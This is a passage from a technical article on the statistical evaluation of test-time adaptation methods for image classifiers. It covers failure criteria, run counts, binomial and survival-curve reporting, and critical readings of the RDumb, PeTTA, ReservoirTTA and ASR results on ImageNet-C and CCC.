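| 10 | 91.7 ± 14.0% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Doloriel and colleagues describe an error that stays moderate for two cycles and then increases sharply, which is true of the mean, but the individual runs probably failed at different times. One broke down in cycle 3 or 4, another got worse over several cycles and had failed by cycle 10, and the last was still declining when the test ended.

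The spread falls from 33.8 points in cycle 4 to 14.0 in cycle 10 because more runs have failed, so the drop is not a sign of growing stability. If all three runs had reached 99.9%, the spread would have been zero.

#### A spread that reaches past 100%

In cycle 10, the mean plus one standard deviation is 105.7%, an impossible error rate. This isn't a mistake in the table, because a standard deviation doesn't mark the range of the scores. But a total above 100% shows that the runs aren't spread symmetrically around the mean.

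Cycle 10 also allows a much firmer inference than cycle 4, because the mean is so close to the limit. Let m be the distance from the mean to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. As long as m is no more than 100/n, the largest possible standard deviation of n runs is

- m√n, if the tester divides by n − 1
- m√(n − 1), if the tester divides by n

Here m is 8.3 points, so the largest possible standard deviation for three runs is 14.4 with the n − 1 formula and 11.7 with the n formula. The published 14.0 is above 11.7, so it can only come from the n − 1 formula.

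The spread is largest when two runs are at exactly 100% and the third is at 75.1%. Since 14.0 is close to that maximum, the actual runs must be close to these values. If the two highest runs are equal, they are at 99.8% and the third is at 75.5%. The two can differ only slightly before the higher one passes 100%, so both must be above 99%. Unlike the inference for cycle 4, this one doesn't depend on which error rates seem credible.

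The reconstructed figures are still averages over 15 domains. The run at 76% may have performed poorly on every corruption, or it may have worked for part of the cycle and then failed.

A t-interval doesn't help with runs like these. For cycle 4, it is 60.9 ± 84.0, or −23% to 145%. Its width correctly reflects how little we can learn about the mean from three runs, but the interval assumes a roughly normal distribution, so it can't show that two runs worked and one failed.

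### One surviving run out of ten

More runs don't solve the problem if the paper prints only the summary. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that update on one image at a time. In one setting, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation goes through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C without resets, and the images arrive in random class order. Every method ran with ten seeds. ReCAP, a method that minimises entropy, has an accuracy of 4.65 ± 14.27% on JPEG compression, the last corruption. The main table gives only the mean, and the spread is in an appendix.

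These figures are accuracies, so the nearest limit is 0%. The standard deviation can be at most 4.65 × √10 = 14.7 points with the n − 1 formula and 4.65 × 3 = 13.95 points with the n formula. The reported spread exceeds 13.95 points, so it must also come from the n − 1 formula. If nine runs are equal and one is higher by D, the standard deviation is D/√10. D is then 45.1 points, which puts nine runs at 0.14% and one at 45.3%.

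Random guessing gives 0.1%, so nine runs had probably collapsed while one still classified almost half of the images correctly. The nine accuracies may differ, but a spread this large requires the best run to reach at least 44% and the other nine to add up to no more than about 2.5 points. No run was near the mean of 4.65%, so the mean alone could mislead a reader into thinking that ReCAP usually retains a little accuracy.

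ReCAP's results on other corruptions have the same pattern. The fog result, 5.13 ± 15.80%, is consistent with nine runs near 0.1% and one near 50%. The brightness result, 6.98 ± 21.51%, is consistent with nine runs near 0.2% and one near 68%.

The spread of the average over all 15 corruptions helps show whether it was the same run each time. The published spreads for the individual corruptions would combine to about 2.8 points if a run's results on different corruptions were unrelated, and to 9.0 if they were perfectly positively correlated. The published figure is 8.28, so one run very probably survived almost the whole stream while the other nine failed early.

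The spread in EATA's result on the same corruption, 38.49 ± 2.63%, is informative. Among n runs, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for ten runs. Every EATA run therefore had an accuracy between 31% and 46%, so the mean is a fair description of all of them.

Reconstruction works less well when the mean is far from both limits. On a stream where each class arrives in one block, SAR's accuracy on JPEG compression is 20.27 ± 24.03%. Six runs near 2% and four near 48% would give about this result, but so would seven near 5% and three near 55%. Some runs did much worse than others, but the mean and spread don't show how many. Hwang and colleagues found similar differences between runs when they reset the model before each corruption, and they say ten seeds are too few to characterize such failures.

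### Missing spreads

Too few papers report spreads for every method they compare. Doloriel and colleagues describe their results as means and standard deviations over three seeds, but their main tables for one cycle and for ten cycles include standard deviations only for their own method, M2A, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in its lead over the other methods.

Readers can still work out how large REM's missing standard deviation would have to be to put the comparison in doubt. In cycle 10 on ImageNet-C, block masking has an error of 33.3 ± 0.1% and REM 36.9%, a difference of 3.6 points. Assuming that REM's figure is also a mean over three runs, and ignoring block masking's small spread, the 95% interval for the difference would include zero only if REM's standard deviation were above 3.6/2.48, or about 1.4 points. REM's error varied by only half a point across ten shuffled cycles,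 so block masking's lead on this ordering is probably real. In a single cycle of CIFAR-10-C, block masking's error is 8.9% and REM's is 9.4%, so a standard deviation of only 0.2 points would leave the result in doubt.

When a table omits the spread, it can also hide a failed run, though the mean may still reveal it. If one of three runs goes from 40% error to 100%, the mean rises by 20 points. None of the other methods in the ten-cycle table has a jump that large, so if their figures are three-run means, no run suddenly collapsed. But if the figures come from single runs, another seed might have failed and the table would not show it.

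Hoang and colleagues report no spreads in their tables for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and they mark only their own method, PeTTA, as an average over five seeds. Averaging five independent runs reduces random variation to 45% of that of a single run, so PeTTA's error would look steadier from cycle to cycle than that of an equally variable method run once. On ImageNet-C, error over 20 cycles averages 60.5% for PeTTA and 62.4% for ROID, but without spreads, readers can't judge whether the 1.9-point difference would persist with other seeds.

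### Very small spreads

Some published spreads are tiny. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) replaces the entropy loss in several methods with a modified version. For a vision transformer adapting to ImageNet-C without resets, the modified ETA has an accuracy of 66.1 ± 0.01% over three seeds. The t-interval extends 0.025 points on either side of the mean. The mean is rounded to a tenth of a point, which can change it by up to 0.05 points, five times the standard deviation.

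A spread of 0.01 means that the result barely changes from one seed to another. In these experiments, the seed controls the order of the samples and the initial conditions. If the corruptions always came in the same order, the spread doesn't show how much the result would change under a different order. For block masking, changing the order of the corruptions made a much larger difference than changing the seed.

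The spread also leaves out the effect of changing the method's settings. Ma and colleagues tested the original Tent with two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. In the continual test, its accuracy was 58.6 ± 0.09% with plain gradient descent and 48.5 ± 0.71% with Adam, which scales each step by the size of recent gradients. Both spreads are small, but the choice of optimizer changed accuracy by about ten points.

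The spread can also be small in one cycle and large in a later one. For low-frequency masking, it grew from 0.4 to 25.3 points within two cycles.

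## Finding and reporting the runs that fail

The operator of a junction camera wants to know how likely an adapting model is to fail, how badly and how soon. A mean and its spread don't show this directly, so a tester has to define failure, run the test enough times to see failures, and describe the bad runs separately from the good ones.

### Setting the failure criterion

The tester should write down the criterion for failure before the first run, because it is too easy afterwards to choose a threshold that a favourite method just passes. The criterion has to specify how bad the result must be, how long it must stay that bad, and whether the criterion applies to one domain or to the average over all of them.

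A failure threshold based on the source model's accuracy works even in hard domains, where a fixed number of points above its error does not. For example, a visit could count as failed if the model's accuracy is less than half the source model's on the same images. The source model that Doloriel and colleagues use gets 73.6% of ImageNet-C's brightness images right, so the limit there is 36.8% accuracy. It gets 91.4% of the contrast images wrong, which puts the limit at 4.3%. With a fixed threshold of ten points, no run could count as failed on contrast, because error can rise by at most 8.6 points.

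Counting every visit below the source model's accuracy would be too sensitive, because a run with 15 domains and 20 cycles has 300 visits, and a model exactly as good as the source model would score slightly below it on many of them by chance. Hwang and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its accuracy on fog is below 5%, which is easy to apply but only catches almost total breakdowns.

A criterion based on the overall average can miss a complete failure in several domains. Doloriel's group reports an example from a test of different ways to hide parts of an image.

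### Temporary and lasting failure

M2A usually hides a single block of each image, but Doloriel and colleagues also tried hiding many separate small squares, either scattered at random or placed on a checkerboard. The table applies the half-accuracy criterion to four of their results for one cycle of ImageNet-C. The percentages in the first column are the shares hidden in the two altered copies of each image that M2A uses.

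| Hidden area | Failed visits | Error on those visits | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, 10% and 20% | None | – | 37.4% |
| Scattered squares, 10% and 20% | Glass, motion and zoom blur | 97.2%, 99.2%, 99.8% | 51.0% |
| Scattered squares, 30% and 60% | Fog | 92.8% | 42.3% |
| Checkerboard, 20% and 40% | Motion blur and all nine later corruptions | 82.0% to 99.9% | 78.5% |

In the second row, the model got almost everything wrong on three consecutive visits. On snow, the next corruption, its error was 43.2%, compared with the source model's 49.9%, and it stayed below the source model's for the rest of the cycle. Its average error of 51.0% is also below the source model's 55.8%, so a criterion based on the overall average would miss this failure. The checkerboard runs with 10% and 20% hidden failed on the same three kinds of blur and also recovered on snow, so the pattern is probably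 not a fluke.

The recovery on snow is informative only if the model kept its weights between corruptions, because a good result would be unsurprising if the researchers had restored the source weights first. As described, M2A carries its updated weights forward without a reset. The table of hiding patterns doesn't repeat this detail, but its average for the single block, 37.39%, matches the 37.4% from the standard continual test.

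Each row is very likely a single run, because all 135 error rates in the full table are multiples of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000, and averages over three seeds would rarely all be such multiples. The table therefore shows that temporary failures happen, but not how often. With 5,000 images per visit and 64 per batch, the three failed visits lasted about 237 updates in total.

The model may have recovered because its weights had become useless only for blurred images and still worked on snow, or because the updates on snow repaired them. A copy of the model frozen at the end of zoom blur and tested on snow would distinguish the two explanations. If the copy already handled snow well, the damage was limited to blur.

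To separate lasting failures from temporary ones, the tester needs a minimum duration. One option is to call a failure lasting if the model fails every visit for a full cycle, which is 15 visits here, and temporary if it recovers sooner. The checkerboard model with 20% and 40% hidden had failed ten visits in a row when the stream ended, so classifying its failure under this rule would have required a longer stream.

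A camera that misses almost every cyclist for one foggy morning has failed, even if it works again by noon. The tester should record such temporary failures and whether a reset ended them, because final accuracy alone doesn't show either. OriTTA, the method of Hwang and colleagues, restores the source weights when the model assigns too many stored images to a single class. On their continual ImageNet-C stream with mixed classes, a ResNet-50 triggered this reset in all ten runs, on average 5.2 times per run.

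### How many runs are enough

Suppose that each run fails with probability p and that the runs are independent. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k failures in n runs:

P(k) = n! / (k! · (n − k)!) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For k = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a test misses the problem. If one run in ten fails, the chance of missing it is 0.9³ ≈ 73% with three runs and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% with ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ log(0.05)/log(0.9) ≈ 28.4, or 29 runs.

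The same formula shows what a test without failures can rule out. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which n clean runs would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs | Chance of missing a 10% failure rate | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5.0% |
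| 100 | 0.003% | 3.0% |

After ten runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in four, the upper bound at 95% confidence. It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring that bound down to 5%. For larger tests, the bound after n runs without a failure is approximately 3/n.

Hwang and colleagues ran enough seeds to measure failure rates, which is unusual. In their first test, which used ten seeds, the results of three entropy-minimising methods, DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen, varied widely on fog, zoom blur and elastic distortion, so the researchers repeated these corruptions with 100 seeds. On fog, accuracy fell below 5% in 66 of 100 runs with DeYO, 62 with SaTeen and 33 with ReCAP. The 95% interval for ReCAP's true failure rate is 24% to 43%. OriTTA had no failures, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3.0%. These rates apply to a single visit, because the researchers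 restored the source model before each corruption.

Their failure count covers only fog. On elastic distortion, ReCAP's accuracy over the 100 seeds was 45.1 ± 8.2%, which is about what three runs near zero and 97 near 46.5% would give. If 3% of runs fail, a set of ten will include no failures about 74% of the time. On the other 12 corruptions, the spreads of the three methods over ten seeds were below one point, so probably none of those runs failed. But with no failures in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 26% for each corruption.

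Comparing failure rates also takes more runs than most tests have. Suppose method A fails in none of ten runs and method B in three of ten. If the three failures were equally likely to occur in any of the 20 runs, all three would be among B's runs in 120 of the 1,140 possible arrangements, or 10.5%. The result is therefore only weak evidence that A fails less often.

Computing time is the main obstacle. Hwang and colleagues reported that, with updates on one image at a time, one pass through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions took 6 hours with ReCAP and 12 hours with SAR on a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, 59 runs of SAR would take about 30 days on one processor. The researchers saved time by repeating only the suspicious corruptions. They could do this because each corruption started from the source weights. In a continual stream, a tester can't run fog alone, since the failure may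 depend on the corruptions that came before it.

### What counts as an independent run

The calculation assumes independent runs drawn from the conditions of interest, which a new seed doesn't guarantee. Hwang and colleagues found that in an earlier version of their code, the stream that presents one class at a time used the same order regardless of the seed. They corrected the error and reran those tests. Comparing the first few hundred image numbers of two runs is a quick way to catch this kind of mistake.

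A tester who cares about failures across orderings of the domains should use a new random ordering for each run, because runs that share an ordering only sample what can happen with that ordering. Suppose one ordering in ten always makes the model fail and the others never do. A tester who runs 29 seeds on one randomly chosen ordering will miss the problem 90% of the time, but a tester who picks a new random ordering for each of the 29 runs will miss it less than 5% of the time.

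Visits within a run are not independent, because the model carries its weights from one to the next. A clean run with 300 visits therefore counts as one trial, and putting n = 300 into the formula would give a bound of 1% that the test doesn't support. The bound also applies only to the tested source model and stream, so 59 clean runs on artificial fog don't show that the failure rate in real fog is at most 5%.

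### Summaries of the worst runs

The following 20 error rates are invented. They are averages over all domains in cycle 10, and the source model's error is 56%:

36, 36, 37, 37, 37, 38, 38, 38, 38, 39, 39, 39, 40, 40, 41, 41, 42, 46, 99, 99

Two runs failed. The table compares common summaries of these runs with what they would be if the last two runs had reached 46% instead of 99%.

| Summary | With two failed runs | With those runs at 46% |
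|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Standard deviation | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| Median | 39% | 39% |
| Interquartile mean | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| 90th percentile | 51.3% | 46.0% |
| Average of the worst four runs | 71.5% | 45.0% |
| Worst run | 99% | 46% |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses it because outliers affect it less. That makes sense for estimating typical performance, but here the tester is looking for the outliers. With 20 runs, the interquartile mean leaves out the five highest errors, which can exclude up to five failed runs.

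This gets worse when the middle half comes from all seeds and benchmarks pooled together, as in that paper. A tester who pooled 20 runs on each of 15 corruptions this way would discard the 75 highest of the 300 errors, which could include every run's result on the three hardest corruptions.

The result of the worst run is easy to understand, but it depends on the number of runs. A method's worst result will usually be worse in 100 runs than in ten, so worst results are only comparable between methods with equal numbers of runs.

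The 90th percentile is the error that 90% of the runs are at or below. In the example, 18 of the 20 runs have an error of 46% or less, so 46% is a valid answer. NumPy's default method interpolates between the 18th and 19th runs and gives 51.3%, an error that no run had. Percentiles in the tail are unreliable with so few runs. The tester should also state how the software calculates them.

The average of the worst fifth of runs, known in finance as conditional value at risk or expected shortfall, reflects how severe the failures are. Here it combines two failed runs with two working ones, so the 71.5% average is again not typical of any of them. It is most useful when reported with the failure rate, which is 10% here (two of 20 runs).

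An exact 95% binomial interval shows how uncertain the failure rate is. For two failures in 20 runs, the interval is 1% to 32%. The lower end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more failures, and the upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of two or fewer.

The bootstrap is another way to calculate intervals. It repeatedly resamples the existing runs with replacement and recalculates the summary each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) recommends resampling the runs of each task separately. On a benchmark of Atari games, five to ten runs per game were enough for reliable intervals around averages over many games, but a reliable interval for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs. These numbers come from programs that learn to play games, so they are only a rough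 guide for test-time adaptation.

However, the bootstrap is a poor choice for rare failures. If all ten runs worked, every bootstrap sample also contains only working runs, so the interval for the failure rate is 0% to 0%. The binomial upper bound of 26% reflects the uncertainty that remains after ten runs much better.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest using performance profiles to judge reliability, because they show the tail of the results even for a single task. For error rates, a profile can plot the share of runs with an error above each level. In the invented example, the curve falls to 10% at an error of 46% and stays there until the error reaches 99%. This flat stretch shows that two runs are far from the rest.

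### Time to failure

An operator who plans to replace the model every few weeks needs to know when failures happen. Averaging the time to failure over only the failed runs is misleading, because it leaves out the runs that were still working when the test ended. Their time to failure is unknown but longer than the test.

A survival curve uses both kinds of run. It shows the estimated share of runs that have not failed by each point in the stream. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the shares that survive each failure time:

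S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all failure times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that fail at time i, and nᵢ is the number still running without failure just before that time. A run that ends early counts in nᵢ until it ends.

Suppose the 20 hypothetical runs should each last 20 cycles, but a computer shutdown ends four working runs after cycle 10. Lasting failures occur in cycles 4, 9 and 15. Each is dated to the 15th failed visit in a row.

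1. In cycle 4, one of 20 runs fails, so S = 19/20 = 95%.
2. In cycle 9, one of the remaining 19 fails, so S = 0.95 × 18/19 = 90%.
3. After cycle 10, four of the 18 working runs end, which leaves 14.
4. In cycle 15, one of these 14 fails, so S = 0.90 × 13/14 = 83.6%.

The estimated chance of a lasting failure within 20 cycles is therefore 16.4%. Counting the four interrupted runs as successes would give 3/20 = 15%, which is too low because some of them might have failed later. Leaving them out would give 3/16 = 18.8%, which ignores their ten clean cycles.

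The method assumes that interruptions are unrelated to failure, which is probably true of a power cut. But if the tester stops a run because it looks bad, or a run crashes because its weights have grown to infinity, treating it as an ordinary interruption makes the adaptation method look safer than it is. The curve also doesn't show what happens after the last cycle of the test.

### A reporting table

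A compact table can hold everything a reader needs to judge the risk. All the results in this example table are invented. The interval for 20 cycles comes from the log-log method, a standard formula for survival curves, and the other two are exact binomial intervals.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Stream | 15 corruptions at severity 5, 5,000 images per visit, same ordering in every cycle of a run |
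| Runs | 20, each with its own ordering and seed; 16 lasted 20 cycles and 4 ended after cycle 10 because of a shutdown |
| Weights | Carried over throughout, no resets |
| Failed visit, defined in advance | Accuracy below half the source model's on the same images |
| Lasting failure, defined in advance | 15 failed visits in a row |
| Lasting failures within 10 cycles | 2 of 20 runs, 10% (95% interval 1% to 32%) |
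| Only temporary failures within 10 cycles | 5 of 20 runs, 25% (95% interval 9% to 49%); four in fog, one in contrast |
| Lasting failures within 20 cycles | 16%, estimated from the survival curve (95% interval 6% to 43%); in cycles 4, 9 and 15 |
| Error in cycle 10, mean ± standard deviation | 45.0 ± 18.6%; source model 56% |
| Error in cycle 10, median and worst run | 39% and 99% |
| Error in cycle 10, average of the worst four runs | 71.5% |
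| Published data | Error of every run on every visit, with orderings and seeds |

The last row matters most because readers can use the individual results to apply a different failure criterion. In this example, those results are 5,400 error rates, which fit in a small text file.

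## Testing methods that claim to stay stable

A method described as stable has to keep its error flat over repeated cycles and below what methods using less compute can achieve. Both are needed because the frozen source model also has a flat error curve over 20 cycles. Three baselines are enough for most tests: the frozen source model, the same model with batch-normalisation statistics recomputed on every batch, and a simple adapting method that resets to the source weights at regular intervals.

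### What the baselines show

Comparison with the frozen model shows whether adaptation helps at all. On heavily corrupted images, the frozen model is a weak baseline because recomputing the normalization statistics already helps a lot. On CCC-Medium, the gradually changing stream of Press and colleagues, the frozen ResNet-50 reaches 17.3% accuracy, recomputed statistics alone reach 27.9%, and EATA reaches 35.4%. EATA beats the frozen model by 18.1 points, but recomputing the statistics gains 10.6 points without changing any weights.

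Comparing a method with recomputed statistics alone can also reverse the conclusion about whether its weight updates help. On CCC-Easy, ETA's accuracy is 41.4% against 34.1% for the frozen model, so it hasn't collapsed by the accuracy definition. But recomputed statistics alone give 42.6%, so ETA's weight updates lowered accuracy by a net 1.2 points over the run.

The second baseline doesn't suit every test, because some networks, including most vision transformers, have no batch-normalisation layers, and a single batch's statistics are misleading in a correlated stream. A good substitute is the tested method's own normalisation with all weight updates turned off. Hoang and colleagues compare their method PeTTA with the frozen model and with LAME, which adjusts the predictions but not the weights. Their tables don't include PeTTA with only its special normalisation layer running, so readers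 can't tell how much of its success comes from that layer.

Periodic resetting is the hardest of the three to beat. It limits how long damage can build up, and using it doesn't require knowing why models fail. A more complicated method's protection against collapse is of little use if the method doesn't outperform periodic resetting.

### RDumb

RDumb is ETA with periodic resets. One interval works like this:

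1. A batch of 64 images arrives, and the model recomputes its batch-normalisation statistics.
2. The model predicts class probabilities for each image and calculates their entropy H.
3. It ignores images with an entropy above H₀ = 0.4 · ln(1000) = 2.76, because those predictions are too uncertain to learn from.
4. It also ignores images whose predictions resemble the average of all earlier predictions. The cosine similarity has to be below 0.05.
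5. Each remaining image gets the weight exp(H₀ − H), and the loss is this weight times H. An image with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 9.6, and one with an entropy of 2 gets 2.1.
6. A gradient step changes the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers.
7. After 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, the model returns to the source weights.

RDumb resets about 117 times in a CCC run of 7.5 million images. Its accuracy on CCC-Medium is 38.9%, 3.5 points above EATA's. The comparison with ETA is more informative because the two methods differ only in the resets, and ETA's accuracy is 1.1%.

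Resetting loses little accuracy here because ETA learns quickly. On the corruptions reserved for tuning, it reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The model therefore spends roughly a fifth of each interval returning to its best accuracy. Resetting too often reduced accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late. Accuracy on the same corruptions was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 updates, 46.4% with resets every 2,000, and 42.1% with resets every 125.

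RDumb limits the damage from adaptation but doesn't prevent forgetting, because each reset erases everything the model learned by adapting, including anything about fog. It can also do worse than the frozen source model. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, against 9.3% for the source model.

RDumb's lead over EATA also depends on the implementation. When Lim and colleagues reran both methods, they measured 39.4% for RDumb and 39.2% for EATA on CCC-Medium, nearly a tie. On CCC-Hard, they measured 9.8% for RDumb but only 0.8% for EATA. Press and colleagues had reported 8.7% for EATA on the same benchmark. A single published number for a baseline is not enough, so testers should rerun the baselines on their own stream.

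### PeTTA

PeTTA tries to avoid resets by watching how far the model has moved from its source state. It builds on RoTTA's teacher and student, and keeps RoTTA's normalisation and small class-balanced memory. Before deployment, someone has to run source images through the model and record the mean μ₀ and the variances Σ₀ of its internal features for each class. During use, PeTTA keeps a running mean μₜ of the features of all images that it assigns to a class. The drift of class y is

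γ = 1 − exp( −(μₜ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μₜ − μ₀) )

Since Σ₀ contains only variances, the exponent is a sum of squared shifts, with each shift measured in standard deviations. Suppose a class had three features whose means moved by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The sum is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29, so γ is 1 − e^(−0.29) ≈ 0.25.

PeTTA averages γ over the classes that it predicts in the current batch. The average γ̄ then controls two settings:

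λₜ = γ̄ · λ₀ and αₜ = (1 − γ̄) · α₀

The strength of the pull back towards the source weights is λ₀γ̄, and the student's share in the teacher's running average is α₀(1 − γ̄). On the corruption datasets, λ₀ is 10 and α₀ is 0.001. At γ̄ = 0.25, the pull is 2.5 and the student's share is 0.00075. At γ̄ = 0.95, the pull is 9.5 and the share is only 0.00005, so the teacher's weights barely change.

The student minimises three terms:

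L = L_CLS + L_AL + λₜ · R(θ)

L_CLS is the usual loss on pseudo-labels, and R measures the distance between the current weights θ and the source weights. L_AL is the anchor loss, which compares predictions instead of weights:

L_AL = −Σ p₀ log p, summed over the classes

Here p₀ is the source model's probability for a class, and p is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two models agree, so it keeps the student close to the source model even when the source model is wrong, as it is on 82% of ImageNet-C images.

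The drift measure has two weaknesses. First, features also move when the weather changes, even if the weights stay the same, so γ̄ can rise in a difficult domain where the model most needs to adapt. Second, the sum grows with the number of features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, and by the formula a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations in each would give γ = 0.99.

#### The ablation

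Hoang and colleagues removed parts of PeTTA and measured the average error over 20 cycles.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull and no anchor loss | 42.6% | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| Fixed pull | 42.0% | 64.6% | 92.9% |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4% | 56.5% | 68.1% |
| Adaptive pull and update rate | 23.9% | 41.4% | 75.7% |
| Adaptive pull and anchor loss | 26.2% | 36.3% | 62.0% |
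| Full PeTTA | 22.8% | 35.1% | 60.5% |

On ImageNet-C, the anchor loss alone, which Hoang and colleagues took from earlier work, accounts for 25 of the 33 points gained. Their own contribution, the adaptive part, adds 7.6 points there and much more on CIFAR-100-C. Slowing the updates gains 1.5 points on average on ImageNet-C, but the gap grows to 6.4 points by cycle 20, when error is 66.6% without the slowdown and 60.2% with the full method.

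The ablation has no version that combines the anchor loss with a fixed pull, so it can't show whether the pull has to be adaptive when the anchor loss is used.

#### The results and the RDumb comparison

PeTTA's average error over 20 ImageNet-C cycles is 60.5%, compared with 62.4% for ROID and 72.8% for RDumb. Over 40 cycles, PeTTA's error is 61.0%. Its 1.9-point lead over ROID is small but probably real if ROID varies about as much between runs as PeTTA, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across five runs, reported in an appendix. On CIFAR-10-C, TRIBE has a lower error than PeTTA over 20 cycles, at 17.5% compared with 22.8%.

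The lead over RDumb needs a correction because Hoang and colleagues' version of RDumb resets 64 times as often as the original. They describe it as resetting after every 1,000 images and attribute that value to its inventors, but the original resets after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Their version gets fewer than 16 updates between resets, while ETA needed about 200 to reach its best accuracy.

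The same appendix fortunately includes longer intervals:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every 1,000 images | 31.9% | 36.6% | 72.8% |
| Reset once per cycle | 24.8% | 35.4% | 67.6% |
| PeTTA | 22.8% | 35.1% | 60.5% |

On ImageNet-C, a cycle has 75,000 images, or about 1,170 batches, which is close to RDumb's default interval, so 7.1 points is a fairer measure of the lead than 12.3. On CIFAR-100-C, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points. Hoang and colleagues call this schedule unrealistic because it requires knowing when a cycle ends. The exact timing does require that knowledge, but a tester using RDumb's default would have used a similar interval.

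The resets in this table also differ from RDumb because they apply to RoTTA, whereas RDumb uses ETA. The substitution is reasonable on the two CIFAR datasets, where EATA, which is close to ETA, does much worse than the source model from the first cycle of the correlated stream. On ImageNet-C, however, EATA's error in the first cycle was only 60.4%, compared with 68.3% for RoTTA, so resetting ETA once per cycle might have come much closer to PeTTA's average of 60.5%. "RoTTA with resets" would be a more accurate name, and the table gives little evidence about how well the original RDumb works.

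The too-frequent resets also affect their test on CCC, which uses a single stream with mixed classes. PeTTA's error there is 64% and RDumb's is 75%. RDumb's accuracy is therefore 25%, lower than the 27.9% that a simpler baseline, recomputing statistics alone, reached on CCC-Medium in the original study, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

PeTTA didn't keep its lead in later reruns. In *ReservoirTTA*'s recurring ImageNet-C stream, its error in cycle 20 was 60.1%, compared with 56.8% for RDumb. Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% accuracy for PeTTA on CCC-Medium, far below RDumb's 39.4%. PeTTA seems strongest on the correlated streams it was built for.

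PeTTA has only one set of weights and no separate memory of conditions such as fog, so it can only limit forgetting by keeping the model from straying far. On ImageNet-C, its error rose from 59.1% in its best cycle to 60.2% in the last, a small increase that may be due to chance. Hoang and colleagues say that this kind of regularisation can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

### ReservoirTTA

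ReservoirTTA, in contrast, keeps separate weights for each condition, so that updates in snow don't overwrite what the model learned in fog. It is an add-on for other methods such as EATA, and it works in five steps:

1. A second, frozen network called VGG-19 processes the batch. The variances of its early features describe the style of the images, such as their contrast and texture.
2. The method compares this style with the centres of the groups it has found so far. If every centre is further away than a threshold, it starts a new group.
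3. A new group gets its own copy of the trainable weights. The copy comes from whichever stored model makes the most confident and varied predictions on the batch.
4. Only the model of the closest group receives the update.
5. For the prediction, the method averages the weights of all stored models, with closer groups counting more.

The method needs no signal when the domain changes. It stores only the weights that adaptation changes, and it takes about 1.3 times as long as EATA alone.

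The main test in *ReservoirTTA* covers 20 cycles and averages five runs. These are the errors on ImageNet-C with the same ordering in every cycle:

| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 20 |
|---|---|---|
| PeTTA | 67.5% | 60.1% |
| RDumb | 59.8% | 56.8% |
| EATA | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| EATA with ReservoirTTA | 58.0% | 51.0% |
| ROID, simplified | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| ROID, simplified, with ReservoirTTA | 56.4% | 52.1% |

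The add-on makes little difference in the first cycle, when every domain is new, and reduces error by 3.4 to 4.9 points in the last. That is the pattern one would expect from a method that remembers returning domains. When the domains returned in an irregular order, EATA's error in cycle 20 still fell from 57.0% to 51.8%. (RDumb's three-point improvement can't be memory, because its weights had returned to the source many times by cycle 20. It may come from where the resets fall within each cycle.)

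Keeping separate models doesn't stop one from failing within its own domain, though. With Tent on CIFAR-100-C, ReservoirTTA prevented a larger increase in error, but error still rose from 38.1% to 44.0% over the 20 cycles. In the driving scenes, Tent with ReservoirTTA fell from 69.1 to 67.6 in fog over ten visits, while the frozen model stayed at 69.1. ReservoirTTA can therefore reduce forgetting, but it depends on the underlying method to prevent collapse.

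A method that stores a separate model for each corruption is also tested less than the number of cycles suggests. If there are 15 corruptions and each visit to one takes 78 updates, each stored model receives 1,560 updates in 20 cycles, while a single model adapting to all of them receives 23,400. The tester would need to run 300 cycles to give every stored model that many updates. A plot of error against updates per stored model would show whether the method is more stable or only degrades more slowly because each model is updated less often.

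A tester should also check whether the method recognises a returning domain, by recording which stored model receives each batch. If fog goes to one model in cycle 2 and another in cycle 9, the method has forgotten fog, even though the first model's weights are still stored.

### Resets that depend on the model's state

RDumb resets on schedule, whether the model is healthy or not. Two methods from 2026 try to reset only when necessary.

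Lim and colleagues call theirs Adaptive and Selective Reset, or ASR. It averages the model's raw outputs over a batch, converts the average into probabilities p, and calculates

C = Σ p log p

C is the entropy with its sign reversed, so a higher value means the predictions are concentrated in fewer classes. C is −6.9 for 1,000 equally likely classes and 0 for a single class. ASR keeps a running average of C and resets when the current value exceeds the average. The average starts high after each reset, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can happen.

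The reset covers only part of the network, starting at the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. The share of layers to restore is

r = r₀ + λᵣ · (C − running average of C)

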